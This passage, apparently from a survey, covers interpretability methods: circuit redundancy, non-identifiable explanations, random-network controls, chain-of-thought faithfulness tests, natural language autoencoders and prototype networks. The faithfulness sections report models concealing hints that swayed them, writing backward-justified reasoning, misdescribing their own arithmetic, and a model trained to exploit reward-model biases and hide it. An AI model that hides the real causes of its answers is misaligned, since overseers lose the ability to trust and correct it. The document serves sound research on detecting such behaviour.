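On ordinary inputs, three circuits match the full network exactly. Choosing the smallest leaves a tie between A and B, and no preference that treats the two units alike can break it. Forcing units to 1 shows that the circuit with both units is the correct one. Here we know which units to force, but in a large network the spare pathway may operate only for some inputs, and nobody knows in advance where to look.

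Trained language models do contain such redundancy. In 2022, Wang and colleagues traced how GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They found attention heads that copy "Mary" to the output. When they ablated these heads, other heads that had contributed little took over, and the model still preferred "Mary". In 2023, McGrath and colleagues found that ablating one attention layer of a language model could cause a later layer to compensate, which they named the hydra effect. It occurred even in models trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches units off during training and might teach a network to cope with missing parts.

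A small ablation effect is therefore weak evidence that a part was unused in the intact model. Testing groups of parts would help, but GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads, which form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three. The practical danger is that researchers wrongly declare a model safe. Barez and colleagues imagine a report that a model's deception circuit is gone, when a backup pathway has emerged after the removal.

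### Counting every explanation of a small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked how many explanations of a network pass the field's own tests. They used networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example has two inputs, two hidden layers of three units each and one output, and it had learned XOR, which returns 1 when exactly one input is 1.

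An explanation here consists of logic gates and their locations in the network. Many formulas compute XOR. One checks whether at least one input is on and whether both are on, then combines the answers. Another checks whether only the first is on and whether only the second is on. Both always give the right output, but they compute different intermediate values. The researchers counted 56 formulas for XOR that use AND, OR and NOT and are no deeper than the network.

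They tested the two strategies that researchers use on larger models. One strategy finds a circuit and then interprets it:

1. List every subnetwork and run it alone, with all other units and connections removed. Keep those with a circuit error of zero.
2. For each unit in such a circuit, look for a logic gate that fits. The unit's activations have to split into a low group, read as 0, and a high group, read as 1, so that the gate turns the values of the units before it into the right group every time.

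This search found 85 perfect circuits. Each had an average of 535.8 valid interpretations, 45,543 in total.

The other strategy starts with a recipe and looks for it in the network. It uses interchange intervention accuracy, which measures whether swapping the value of a step in the recipe has the same effect on the output as swapping the activations of the units assigned to that step. Suppose a recipe for XOR includes the step "both inputs are on". For the input (1, 1), the step's value is 1 and the recipe returns 0. If we replace that value with the one from the input (1, 0), which is 0, the recipe returns 1. The network should then also return 1 when we run it on (1, 1) with the assigned units' activations copied from the run on (1, 0). The score is the share of input pairs, 16 for XOR, on which the recipe and the network agree. Méloux and colleagues tried only two recipes in this example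 and found 159 assignments with a perfect score, some for each recipe.

They then trained many networks with hidden layers of two to five units on various logic gates. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect assignments rose from 8 to 3,700. These medians leave out networks in which the search found no valid explanation. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect assignment, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. The circuit counts are lower bounds, because the search skipped circuits that included 70% or more of the network and never assigned one gate to several units.

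The totals exaggerate how many different explanations there are. Two circuits that differ in a single connection count as separate explanations, and so does the same computation found in two places. Such small networks also have very few distinct inputs, so an explanation can easily agree with the network on all of them. More demanding training reduced some of the counts but did not remove the problem. Networks that learned several gates at once had significantly fewer explanations, though the decline was no longer significant beyond four gates. Random noise in the training inputs reduced the number of circuits but increased the number of interpretations.

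The researchers also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. Its early layers are too big to search, so the researchers examined only the last part, whose layers have three units each, and found 3,209 valid circuits there. If the early layers contain any valid circuit, the whole network has at least 3,209. These results don't show how many explanations would fit a large language model. But anyone who refers to "the circuit" for a behaviour assumes there is only one, and the criteria in use did not guarantee that even for XOR.

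### Identifiability

Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the available evidence could, in principle, determine it uniquely. Méloux and colleagues apply the term to explanations. Given fixed criteria, an explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that meets them.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes this precise by listing three choices behind any explanation. Researchers choose the questions that it should answer, such as "what is the output if unit A is forced to 1?", the forms it may take, such as circuits or linear classifiers, and a way to measure error. The quality of an explanation e is then its average error over the questions q:

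L(e) = average over q of D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q)

D is the chosen measure of error. The problem is identifiable if a single explanation has the lowest L. In the network with units A and B, three circuits tie at L = 0 when the questions cover only ordinary inputs, but only one remains after adding questions about forced units. If at least one explanation answers every question perfectly, including the added ones, then adding questions can rule out some of the tied explanations but can't introduce new ones.

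When many explanations fit because the evidence consists only of inputs and outputs, or of correlations, researchers can allow fewer kinds of explanation. When many fit because the network really has several pathways that can each produce the behavior, they need more varied interventions. Preferring simple explanations helps in neither case, and sparsity did not single out one explanation in the networks Méloux and colleagues studied.

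Ambiguity also arises outside exhaustive searches. In 2023, Chughtai and colleagues reverse-engineered networks trained on group operations, a kind of abstract arithmetic, and proposed an algorithm for how they work. Stander and colleagues argued in 2024 that this account was incomplete and offered another. In 2025, Wu and colleagues showed that both were incomplete and fitted them into a broader account. Barez and colleagues conclude that such findings are the best explanation that current evidence supports, not a definitive theory of the computation.

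### A random BERT that seems to know about sentiment

Faulty statistics can produce an explanation even where there is nothing to explain. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* demonstrates this with a BERT model whose weights are all random. The researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it and averaged each layer's activations over the tokens. They then looked in two ways for a link between these averages and whether the review was positive or negative.

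They first correlated the sentiment labels with the principal components of each layer, the directions in which its activations vary most. Several correlations passed the usual threshold of p < 0.05, but 120 tests on pure noise would yield about six such results. A multiple-comparison correction, such as dividing the threshold by the number of tests, should remove these correlations. They also trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts sentiment from a layer's activations, and it did better than chance. Correcting for the number of tests does not address this result, because the probe can use the consistent pattern that even a random network gives each word.

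A comparison with random networks does address it. The researchers trained probes on a normal BERT and on 100 versions with random weights, and computed

p = (1 + number of random networks that do at least as well) / (number of random networks + 1)

Every layer of the trained model did much better than guessing, but no layer differed significantly from the random networks. For predicting parts of speech, only the middle layers differed significantly. The comparison with random networks separates what the trained network has computed from what it received, so the other layers may still contain part-of-speech information, much of which is already present in the word embeddings.

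The same test can also support a finding. Another probe predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of a small Pythia model. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variation, and adding random layers on top reduced this to about 38%. The final layers of the trained model did significantly better than the random layers, so training had added some geographical structure.

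The paper separates four kinds of failure that often get lumped together:

- **Estimation error.** The result varies with the sample, the random seed or the number of tests, as with the sentiment correlations.
- **Misspecification.** Even the best explanation of the permitted form fits poorly, as when a weighted sum stands in for the two-switch unit.
- **Non-identifiability.** Several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
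- **Mismatch.** Researchers measure one thing and make a claim about another. A probe shows that sentiment is readable from a layer, not that the network uses it.

The random BERT example involves both estimation error and mismatch. Better statistical practice reduces estimation error, and random controls catch much of the mismatch, but neither can single out one explanation when several fit the evidence equally well.

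The proposed remedy is to treat every explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers would state the questions, permitted forms of explanation and error measure in advance, report the remaining error, and compare the result with suitable random networks. If several explanations remain, they would publish all of them, much as a medical trial reports a confidence interval. This is feasible for large models because some controls require only one extra run each, and 20 controls are enough to reach p < 0.05. Researchers could still choose questions that favour a preferred explanation, but they would have to disclose those questions.

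### Do several explanations matter?

Some explanations seem to disagree only because they describe a network at different levels. The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished the goal of a computation, the algorithm that achieves it and the physical implementation. For the XOR network, "it detects whether the inputs differ", a particular sequence of gates, and the list of weights could all be correct. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, add that how good an explanation is depends on its purpose and the precision required. Someone who wants to nudge a model's behaviour can accept a rougher explanation than someone who must guarantee its safety.

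This does not explain away the rival explanations counted for XOR, because those gate sequences compete at the same level and for the same purpose. Ayonrinde and Jaburi do not consider all such rivals equally good. They call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful only if its intermediate steps match the model's activations at each layer. Méloux and colleagues similarly suggest requiring an explanation to account for every state of the network and justify whatever it leaves out. Many assignments passed interchange interventions, which already test intermediate steps, so a stricter criterion would have to examine more than the output after each swap.

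A more radical reply is that an explanation need only support prediction and control. Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics, for example, posit different basic quantities but predict the same results, and physicists use both. A dispute about patching illustrates this reply. Makelov and colleagues warned in 2023 that patching a chosen direction in a layer's activations can activate a dormant pathway, one the model does not normally use, and so misrepresent its mechanism. Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that their explanations still allowed people to predict and manipulate the model. Both groups could be right, because the first wanted an explanation to describe the mechanism the model normally uses, while the second wanted it to support prediction and control.

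However, an explanation that predicts a network's output may not be enough to control it. In the network with units A and B, the circuit that contains only A predicts every ordinary output, but switching A off leaves the output unchanged because B is still there. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* accepts the pragmatic aim but points out that a test of usefulness also needs a random control for comparison.

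### One token and a long answer

Most circuit methods explain a single number, usually the score of one next token. Many were built for narrow tasks with matched pairs of prompts, and they average their results over a set of examples. Newer methods find a circuit for one prompt. Circuit Tracer, which Ameisen and colleagues presented in 2025, replaces the model's feed-forward layers with a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. The transcoder uses a few readable features to imitate what those layers compute. Circuit Tracer then draws a graph of how strongly each active feature influences the others and the output.

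The graph covers only part of the computation. The transcoder is an approximation, and the method holds the attention patterns fixed, so the graph can show what information moved between tokens but not why the model attended to particular tokens. People also have to prune and group the features before they can read the graph. Training a transcoder for a model with 9 billion parameters can take thousands of GPU-hours.

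These gaps multiply in a long answer. A model writes a 500-token answer by making 500 predictions, each with its own graph, and each token it chooses becomes part of the input for the next prediction. A graph for token 400 can show that the model relied on a claim at token 120, but explaining why it made that claim takes another graph. Explaining why the answer took one direction also requires combining the graphs, which is a separate task from drawing them.

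Part of the explanation may also lie outside the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish a model, which returns probabilities for the next token, from a system, which samples tokens, calls tools or combines several models. They expect explanations of the model alone to be insufficient when a system does much of its work by repeating these steps. Their argument is conceptual rather than experimental, but it follows from what the methods measure.

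Because these analyses cover only part of a network, Barez and colleagues advise researchers to state which part they examined. They would rather researchers report finding no deception circuit among the connections with the top 10% of attribution scores than claim that no such circuit exists.

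## Explanations a language model writes about its own decisions

The tracing methods in the last section take a few hours of human effort even for a prompt of a few dozen words, according to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025). Anyone can ask a language model why it gave an answer and get a fluent reply in seconds, but the reply may not describe what produced the answer.

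An explanation that a model writes after its answer cannot have influenced that answer. A chain of thought comes before the answer and can help cause it, because the model's input includes everything it has written so far each time it chooses the next token.

The reasoning a model writes before its answer need not be the only cause of that answer. Suppose a prompt asks which of four drugs suits a patient and mentions that a professor favours drug B. The model writes three sentences in favour of B and then answers B. If deleting the sentences changes the answer, they helped cause it. The professor's remark may have helped cause it too, although none of the sentences mentions it. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two properties that a chain of thought can have separately: causal faithfulness, which requires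 the answer to depend on the text, and explanatory faithfulness, which requires the text to reflect how the model reached its decision.

### How Claude added 36 and 59

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced computations inside Claude Haiku 3.5, including how it adds 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. The model estimates the sum and, in parallel, works out its last digit exactly. If the estimate puts the sum between 88 and 97, for example, and the last digit is 5, the answer must be 95.

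When asked how it had reached 95, the model described the school method of carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating people's written explanations, but had to develop its own way of doing arithmetic because no text showed it how to add inside a network. The method it described adds the numbers correctly, so a user who checked it would find no mistake.

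The evidence that the model uses the two routes is stronger than the evidence that it does nothing else. The tracing covers only part of the computation, so it could easily miss a carrying step in the rest. Even so, the model's account leaves out both routes that the researchers found.

Researchers can use the same methods to check a chain of thought. When Claude needed the square root of 0.64, the researchers found features for the intermediate step it had written down, the square root of 64. When it needed the cosine of a large number, it sometimes claimed to have done a calculation that they found no trace of. When they gave it a hint about the answer to a hard problem, it sometimes worked backwards from the hint and wrote steps that would lead to that answer. Those steps may have influenced the answer, but a reader would mistake them for how the model found it.

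### The hint test

Researchers can test for undisclosed influences on a large scale without looking inside a model:

1. Ask a multiple-choice question and record the model's answer.
2. Ask it again with a hint that points to a different option, such as "a professor thinks the answer is B".
3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to the option in the hint.
4. Count how many of the chains of thought in these cases mention the hint.

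The result is a rate:

faithfulness rate = cases that mention the hint / cases in which the hint changed the answer

If a hint changes 40 answers and the model mentions it in 10 of those cases, the rate is 25%. The third step ensures that the hint made a difference. It also discards every case in which the model would have chosen the hinted option anyway, so the test doesn't cover decisions supported by both the hint and the model's own reasoning, either of which would have been enough.

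Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023 with tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult problems for language models. Their hints included answers attributed to an authority and example questions whose correct answers followed a positional pattern. The hints systematically influenced the models' answers, but the chains of thought did not mention them.

In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied the test to reasoning models, which training has taught to write long chains of thought. They used six kinds of hint:

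- an expert's opinion
- an answer the model had supposedly given earlier
- a visual pattern
- metadata that contained the answer
- information about how a grader would score the answer
- information obtained unethically, such as a leaked answer key

When a hint changed its answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Chains of thought that left out the hint were longer than those that mentioned it. When the researchers trained models with reinforcement learning that rewarded them for using hints, the models mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time.

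Young (2026) extended the test to 12 open-weight models in *Lie to Me*. Each model answered 498 questions once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint, 41,832 runs in total. The hints changed 10,276 answers. Faithfulness rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and depended more on a model's family and training method than on its size. The models mentioned hints about an earlier answer least often (35.5%), followed by hints about an expert's opinion (53.9%).

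How often a model mentions a hint can depend heavily on the type of hint. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 mentioned 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones on logic puzzles. A single rate for a model therefore partly reflects which hints researchers chose.

### The reasoning text and the visible answer

Many reasoning models write their chain of thought in a separate text, which users may not see. The table covers 10,506 cases from *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) in which a model chose the option suggested by a misleading hint. Young searched both the reasoning text and the visible answer for keywords related to each hint.

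| | Answer mentions the hint | Answer omits the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning text mentions the hint | 32.4% | 55.4% |
| Reasoning text omits the hint | 0.5% | 11.8% |

Someone who read only the answers would have missed the hint in 67.2% of these cases. The gap was largest for GPT-OSS-120B, which used the keywords in 93% of its reasoning texts and in none of its 819 answers. Qwen3.5-27B mentioned the hint in its reasoning but not in its answer in 19.6% of cases.

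Models may be concealing what they have noticed, or an answer may simply be a short summary that leaves out most of the reasoning, whatever its content. Young proposes that the difference comes from training rather than intentional deception. Rewards that depend only on whether the answer is correct may teach a model to keep the hint in its reasoning text, where it is useful, but leave it out of its answer, where it could look suspicious.

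Keyword matching is also a crude measure. The keywords for a visual pattern include "pattern" and "sequence", so a chain of thought about a DNA sequence would count as mentioning the hint even if the model had ignored it. Keyword matching would also miss a reference to a professor as "the person who seems knowledgeable".

### Deciding what counts as a mention

*Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) applied three classifiers to the same 10,276 cases in which a hint changed a model's answer.

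| Classifier | Cases counted as faithful |
|---|---|
| Keyword patterns | 74.4% |
| Keyword patterns, followed by a panel of language models as judges | 82.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge | 69.7% |

Claude Sonnet 4 applied a stricter standard that required the hint to play a real part in the reasoning. Its rate for Qwen3.5-27B differed from the panel's by 30.6 percentage points, although it was more lenient than the panel for two other models.

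For hints about an expert's opinion, the classifiers hardly agreed on individual cases, with agreement as low as 0.06 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. In the keyword study, this kind of hint went unmentioned in both texts in only 2.4% of cases, whereas Claude Sonnet 4 counted just 53.9% of such cases as faithful. Both results could be accurate, because a model can mention the professor's view and then argue for the same option on other grounds, without admitting that the hint mattered.

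These differences make it unsafe to compare rates across studies. Chen and colleagues used a different classifier to get the 39% they reported for DeepSeek-R1, so any difference between that figure and the 2026 results could come from the models, the classifier, or both. Comparing models within one study is safer, but their ranking may still depend on the classifier.

A model could also score 100% by listing every detail of every prompt, even though its explanations would not show which details mattered, because the rate covers only the cases in which a hint changed the answer.

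### Influence that passes through the reasoning

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), Zaman and Srivastava question the premise of the test. They argue that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint, because a hint can affect the answer by changing the reasoning.

One of their examples asks whether a coin can travel across a sea of mercury. Without a hint, the model reasoned that the coin would probably sink and answered no. They include this example among the cases in which a hint, here attributed to a professor, changed the reasoning but was not mentioned in it. Suppose the hint leads the model to consider that mercury is denser than the coin and conclude that the coin floats. The text would accurately give the steps that led to "yes" but wouldn't explain why the model took those steps instead of the earlier ones.

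To support their argument, they took chains of thought that the hint test had classified as unfaithful and scored them with measures of whether the answer depends on the reasoning. Some scored as faithful. This is good evidence that the hint test does not detect every kind of faithfulness, but it and these measures assess different properties, so passing one does not invalidate a failure on the other.

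Leaving out the professor matters little to a student who wants a sound argument about mercury, but it hides the most important fact from someone who wants to know whether a model gives in to authority. The backward reasoning that Anthropic traced also limits the defence, because the hint acted through the steps there too, but the model chose those steps to reach the hinted answer. To distinguish this from a hint that prompted a better argument, researchers need to know how the model would have reasoned if the hint had pointed to a different answer.

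### Cutting, editing and unlearning the reasoning

Other measures test whether the answer depends on the chain of thought by changing it and letting the model answer again.

| Measure | What researchers change | What it can show if the answer changes |
|---|---|---|
| Truncation | They cut the text off early and make the model answer | The missing steps mattered |
| Corruption | They insert mistakes or change numbers | The answer depends on the altered content |
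| Filler tokens | They replace the reasoning with meaningless text | The content mattered, and not only the extra length |
| Unlearning | They adjust the model's weights to erase one reasoning step | The answer depended on what the step expresses |

In 2023, Lanham and colleagues truncated and paraphrased the chains of thought of Claude models and added mistakes to them. The models' answers depended on this text much more in some tasks than in others. Faithfulness in this sense may therefore depend on both the model and the task, so a result on arithmetic may not carry over to questions about law.

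If the answer stays the same after a researcher edits the text, the result is harder to interpret. The model may be able to work out the answer without writing anything, in which case either the text or the internal computation is enough to produce it. The model may also have used the text but corrected the edit. For example, if a researcher changes 12 to 13, the model may notice the mistake and give the same answer as before.

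Deleting the sentence "Paris is in France" from a model's written reasoning leaves the fact in its weights, where the model can still use it. Unlearning, which Tutek and colleagues applied to individual reasoning steps in 2025, partly addresses this by trying to remove the fact itself. Changing weights can damage knowledge that other answers need, so researchers have to check that the model still behaves normally elsewhere.

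Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, compare the steps a model relies on with the steps that its text presents as support. For each step, they identify the smallest set of earlier steps from which it follows. They then measure two quantities:

D₁ = Σ I(step; other earlier steps | question, supporting steps)

D₂ = Σ I(step; supporting steps | question)

Here I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The sums include the final answer as a step. The unfaithful share is D₁/(D₁ + D₂). Suppose a chain of thought states that a train covered 60 km in the first hour, that it was raining, and that the train covered 40 km in the second hour. The total of 100 km follows from the two distances. If the distances provide 3 bits of information about the model's next step and the rain provides 1 more bit, the unfaithful share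 for that step is 25%.

This unfaithful share was consistently higher when the model was less certain of its answer, but it was only weakly or inconsistently related to whether the answer was correct. A correct answer is therefore little evidence that the text shows what the model relied on. However, the measure depends on finding the right supporting steps, and a step might depend on other text for harmless reasons, such as matching its wording.

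Different measures often disagree. Young cites a study by Parcalabescu and Frank that found diverging results on the same data. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) tests several detectors on chains of thought already labelled faithful or unfaithful. On five datasets from the model Qwen3, a language model judging the text averaged a balanced accuracy of about 0.58, where guessing gives 0.5. Early answering, a truncation test, reached about 0.61. The researchers' own method, which follows changes in the model's activations during the reasoning, reached 0.75. The comparison somewhat favours this method because, unlike the other two, it had learned from labelled examples. The judge's result still suggests that people can't expect to recognize unfaithful reasoning reliably by reading it.

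### Answers settled before the text ends

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, used truncation to find the point at which a model settles on its answer. They split each chain of thought into sentences, cut it off after each one, and added a phrase that makes the model answer immediately. For the text up to sentence i, they recorded the confidence p_i, which is the probability of the most likely answer token. The commitment boundary is the sentence with the largest rise:

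i* = the i that maximizes p_i − p_{i−1}

Suppose the confidence is 0.20 with no reasoning, then 0.25, 0.30, 0.90, 0.91 and 0.90 after five successive sentences. The boundary is the third sentence, where confidence rises by 0.60. The researchers also checked whether the answer at each point matched the final one. Their threshold for a real guess was the midpoint between the first and last confidence, here 0.55.

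One study tested three models on mathematics, logic puzzles and science questions, and kept only cases in which the reasoning improved the result. In 3,119 chains of thought from gpt-oss-20b, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest. Some rise must be the largest, so a boundary always exists, but a ratio of 4.6 means the change was usually sudden. Gemma-4-26B often settled on its answer after 13% to 23% of the text, and gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%. Much of the remaining text contained doubts and repeated checks, although the model's answer had stopped changing.

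Before the boundary, the text was more closely related to the outcome. The models often made one or more confident guesses that they later revised, and chains of thought with such guesses were more than twice as long as those without them. These revisions are evidence that some of the written deliberation is genuine.

To test the two parts separately, the researchers randomly changed numbers in gpt-oss-20b's chains of thought by 1 to 5. The model kept its answer in 61% of runs when they changed 20% of the numbers before the boundary, and in 95% when they changed 20% of the numbers after it. When they changed half of the numbers, it kept its answer in 27% and 72% of runs, respectively.

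The comparison is slightly uneven because the model was given only the text up to the boundary in the first condition, but in the second it could still copy the answer from the intact earlier reasoning. The later text also had some influence, since changing half of its numbers altered 28% of the answers. A check that finds no mistake leaves the answer unchanged, but it can still be useful because finding a mistake might have changed the answer. The results support the claim that later sentences rarely affected the answer in these cases, but not the stronger claim that checking never does.

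### Training a model to name what changed its answer

Cheah and colleagues tried to improve explanations by turning a faithfulness test into a reward. They inserted a word or phrase into a question and compared the model's answers before and after. In one illustration, the question asks why Jordan stayed late at the office to finish a colleague's report, and the model answers "to be helpful". If adding "secretly" before "stayed late" changes the answer to "to take credit", a faithful explanation should mention that word.

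The model receives a reward of 1 if it mentions the inserted words when they changed its answer, or omits them when they did not, and 0 otherwise. This closes the loophole in the hint test, because mentioning everything earns no reward when the insertion had no effect.

To measure the result over a dataset, they used Phi-CCT, the correlation between whether an insertion changed the answer and whether the explanation mentioned it. Suppose 40 of 100 insertions change the answer, and the model mentions 30 of those 40 and 12 of the other 60. The hint test would give a rate of 75%, while the correlation is

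(30 × 48 − 10 × 12) / √(40 × 60 × 42 × 58) ≈ 0.55

The model mentioned 42 insertions and left out 58, of which 48 were harmless and 10 were influential. A model that mentioned every insertion would score 0.

The researchers first taught two small models, Llama3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, to predict, when asked, whether an insertion would change their answer. The correlation between their predictions and the actual effects rose from near zero to over 0.66, but the models still did not mention the influential words in their explanations.

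Reinforcement learning with the reward raised Phi-CCT from near zero to as much as 0.664, and to 0.691 on kinds of questions not included in training. The researchers also checked for cheating, such as copying long parts of the question or writing less to avoid mentioning the wrong word.

Transfer between kinds of influence was much weaker. After training on random insertions, Llama3.1-8B showed some improvement on phrases that revealed the user's opinion, but Qwen3-8B did not. Neither model improved on random insertions after training on opinion phrases. This weak transfer matters because the training needs an influence that researchers can insert and remove, so a model might learn to report inserted words and still omit a prejudice that no single insertion produces. A model can also earn the reward by learning which kinds of words usually change answers, without any access to the process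 behind a particular answer.

### Turning activations into text

OpenAI has said that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, which it began releasing in September 2026, is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Some researchers try to get explanations from a model's activations instead of from the text it writes.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, present a method from Anthropic that resembles a sparse autoencoder but uses sentences instead of a list of latents. It consists of two modified copies of the model under study:

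1. The verbalizer receives an activation h, the list of numbers at one token in one layer, and writes four or five short snippets of text about it.
2. The reconstructor reads only this text and tries to reproduce h.

Training reduces the average squared distance between h and the reconstruction ĥ. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, and the verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward when its text leads to a smaller error. The researchers report the fraction of variance explained:

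FVE = 1 − average ‖h − ĥ‖² / average ‖h − h̄‖²

Here h̄ is the average activation. If always guessing the average gives an error of 10 and the reconstruction gives an error of 3, the FVE is 0.7. The autoencoders for Claude Haiku 3.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

This objective doesn't require the text to be true or even readable. In early experiments, some verbalizers began producing garbled text while the reconstruction improved. The researchers therefore first train both copies on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote, and they add a penalty to keep the verbalizer's writing close to that starting point. They asked Claude Opus 4.5 to describe in the summaries what a model reading the text must be "thinking about", so some of the language about thoughts in the results may come from these examples and not from the activations.

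Šekrst and Geld argue that a successful reconstruction shows only that the text identifies the activation, not that it explains what the activation does. A passport number similarly identifies a person without describing them. Even a false sentence could help with reconstruction if the reconstructor has learned which activation usually goes with it.

### How accurate the text is

Claims about the prompt the model was reading are the easiest to check. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract such claims from the autoencoder's texts for Claude Opus 4.6 and judge them. A substantial share were false, and that share stayed roughly constant throughout training. Claims about the theme of a passage were more often true than claims about names or quotations. For a passage on Korean historical records, the verbalizer generated a reference to a particular chronicle that was not in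 the passage. Claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true.

Removing a true claim from the text usually harmed the reconstruction more than removing a false one, which suggests that accuracy helps somewhat. But the effect was too noisy to show whether any single claim was true. The researchers also tested for a hidden code between the two copies by paraphrasing the text, shuffling its points and translating it into French. These changes made the reconstruction only slightly worse, so most of the useful information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

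These checks do not cover claims about the model's own processing, the ones people most want to verify. To test those claims, the researchers changed the text and observed the effect on the model. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to write a line that rhymes with "grab it", the verbalizer's text referred to a rabbit. The researchers replaced the rabbit with a mouse throughout, reconstructed activations from both versions, and added the difference between the two reconstructions to the model's activation. The model then ended the line with "mouse" or "house" instead of "rabbit" about half the time.

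The edited text contained the word "mouse", so the added difference might just have made that word more likely. A second experiment avoided this problem. The prompt asked for an odd number but indicated that even numbers would earn a reward, and the model usually chose an even one. The researchers then changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the verbalizer's text and added the resulting difference, and the model chose odd numbers more often than it did after a random change. They take this as evidence that the text captured the model's belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld reply that the difference may act like an added instruction that even numbers are penalized. Adding the difference did affect the answer, but this does not settle whether the activation represents a belief, the instructions or a tendency towards certain outputs. The result is also fragile, since small changes to the prompt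 affected whether the model chose even numbers at all.

The researchers also looked for signs that a model represents a situation as a test without saying so. They sampled 50 tokens from each response and flagged the response if the text for any of them referred to a test. This flagged more than 5% of responses on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those the model never mentioned a test in its own words. In transcripts of ordinary programming work, it flagged 4% of responses. With 50 texts per response, even a false alarm in one text per thousand would flag about 5% of responses.

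Making test prompts more realistic tended to lower the count, and steering the model's activations towards or away from a direction associated with tests changed the count as expected, so the signal is probably not pure noise. But as Šekrst and Geld point out, a representation of artificial prompts or benchmark formatting would respond to the same changes, so the experiments don't show that the model believed it was being tested.

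In a harder test, researchers trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit known biases in the system that scored its responses, and to conceal this. An AI agent then had to find the cause of the model's behaviour. Agents given the autoencoder's texts could succeed without access to the model's training data, while agents given sparse autoencoders could not do so reliably. However, the texts from a natural language autoencoder trained on a later layer often mentioned individual biases but did not mention the scoring system. The absence of a topic from the text is therefore weak evidence that the model does not represent it.

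*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested whether the autoencoder's texts contain information that a model does not give when asked. It used documents with known properties, including the age group of a blog's author, the period a book was written in, and the native language of an essay's author. The researchers asked Qwen3-8B for these properties with 32 wordings, showing it either the document or only the autoencoder's texts for four to eight activations. With almost every wording, it answered more accurately from the texts than from the document.

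This is good evidence that the method can bring out information in the activations that the model's ordinary answers leave out. As with the probes in the last section, it does not show that the model uses that information in its decisions.

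## Networks built to decide through prototypes or named concepts

The methods in the earlier sections explain networks that were not designed to be explained. Another approach is to restrict a network's design before training so that its output is a sum of terms a person can read. The explanation is then a record of the computation, at least for the steps the design covers.

### Rudin's argument

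The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for this approach in her 2019 paper *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, which recommends using readable models instead of black boxes. She argued that if an explanation matched a black-box model on every input, it would be equivalent to the model, so nobody would need the black box. If it matches on only 90% of inputs, it is wrong about the other 10%, and a person affected by a decision cannot tell whether their case is among them.

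She also rejected the assumption that readable models must be less accurate. One of her examples was COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. A list of three short rules about age, sex and previous offences predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, and anyone can check it by hand.

That example comes from a small table whose columns already have meaning, which is where her claim is strongest. Individual pixels have no such meaning, and Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025), in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, note that black-box models typically do better than readable ones at image classification. Many developers also now start from a large network that someone else trained, and Turbé, Bjelogrlic and colleagues (2025), in *Tell me why*, report criticism that earlier readable designs could not use such networks.

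Zachary Lipton raised a more basic objection in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*. A weighted sum with thousands of terms or a very long list of rules can be harder to follow than a small neural network. Even a short sum helps only if the reader knows what its terms stand for, and in an image classifier, a network has to compute those terms.

### How ProtoPNet scores an image

In 2019, Rudin developed ProtoPNet with Chen, Li and other colleagues to apply her argument to photographs. It classifies a bird by comparing parts of the picture with parts of training pictures, so a user can read the decision as "this looks like that".

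In the version that Schlinge and colleagues tested, the network works as follows:

1. An ordinary image network turns the photograph into a grid of 7 by 7 cells. Each cell holds a vector, here a list of 128 numbers.
2. Each class has its own prototypes, typically ten, which are also vectors of 128 numbers. The network measures the squared distance d² between every prototype and every cell and converts it into a similarity.
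3. For each prototype, it keeps only the highest of the 49 similarities.
4. It multiplies each of these by a weight for the class and adds up the results to get the class score.

The similarity is

s = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

where ε is a small constant that keeps s finite when the distance is zero. The table shows an invented case with three prototypes and ε = 0.0001.

| Prototype | d² | Similarity | Weight | Contribution |
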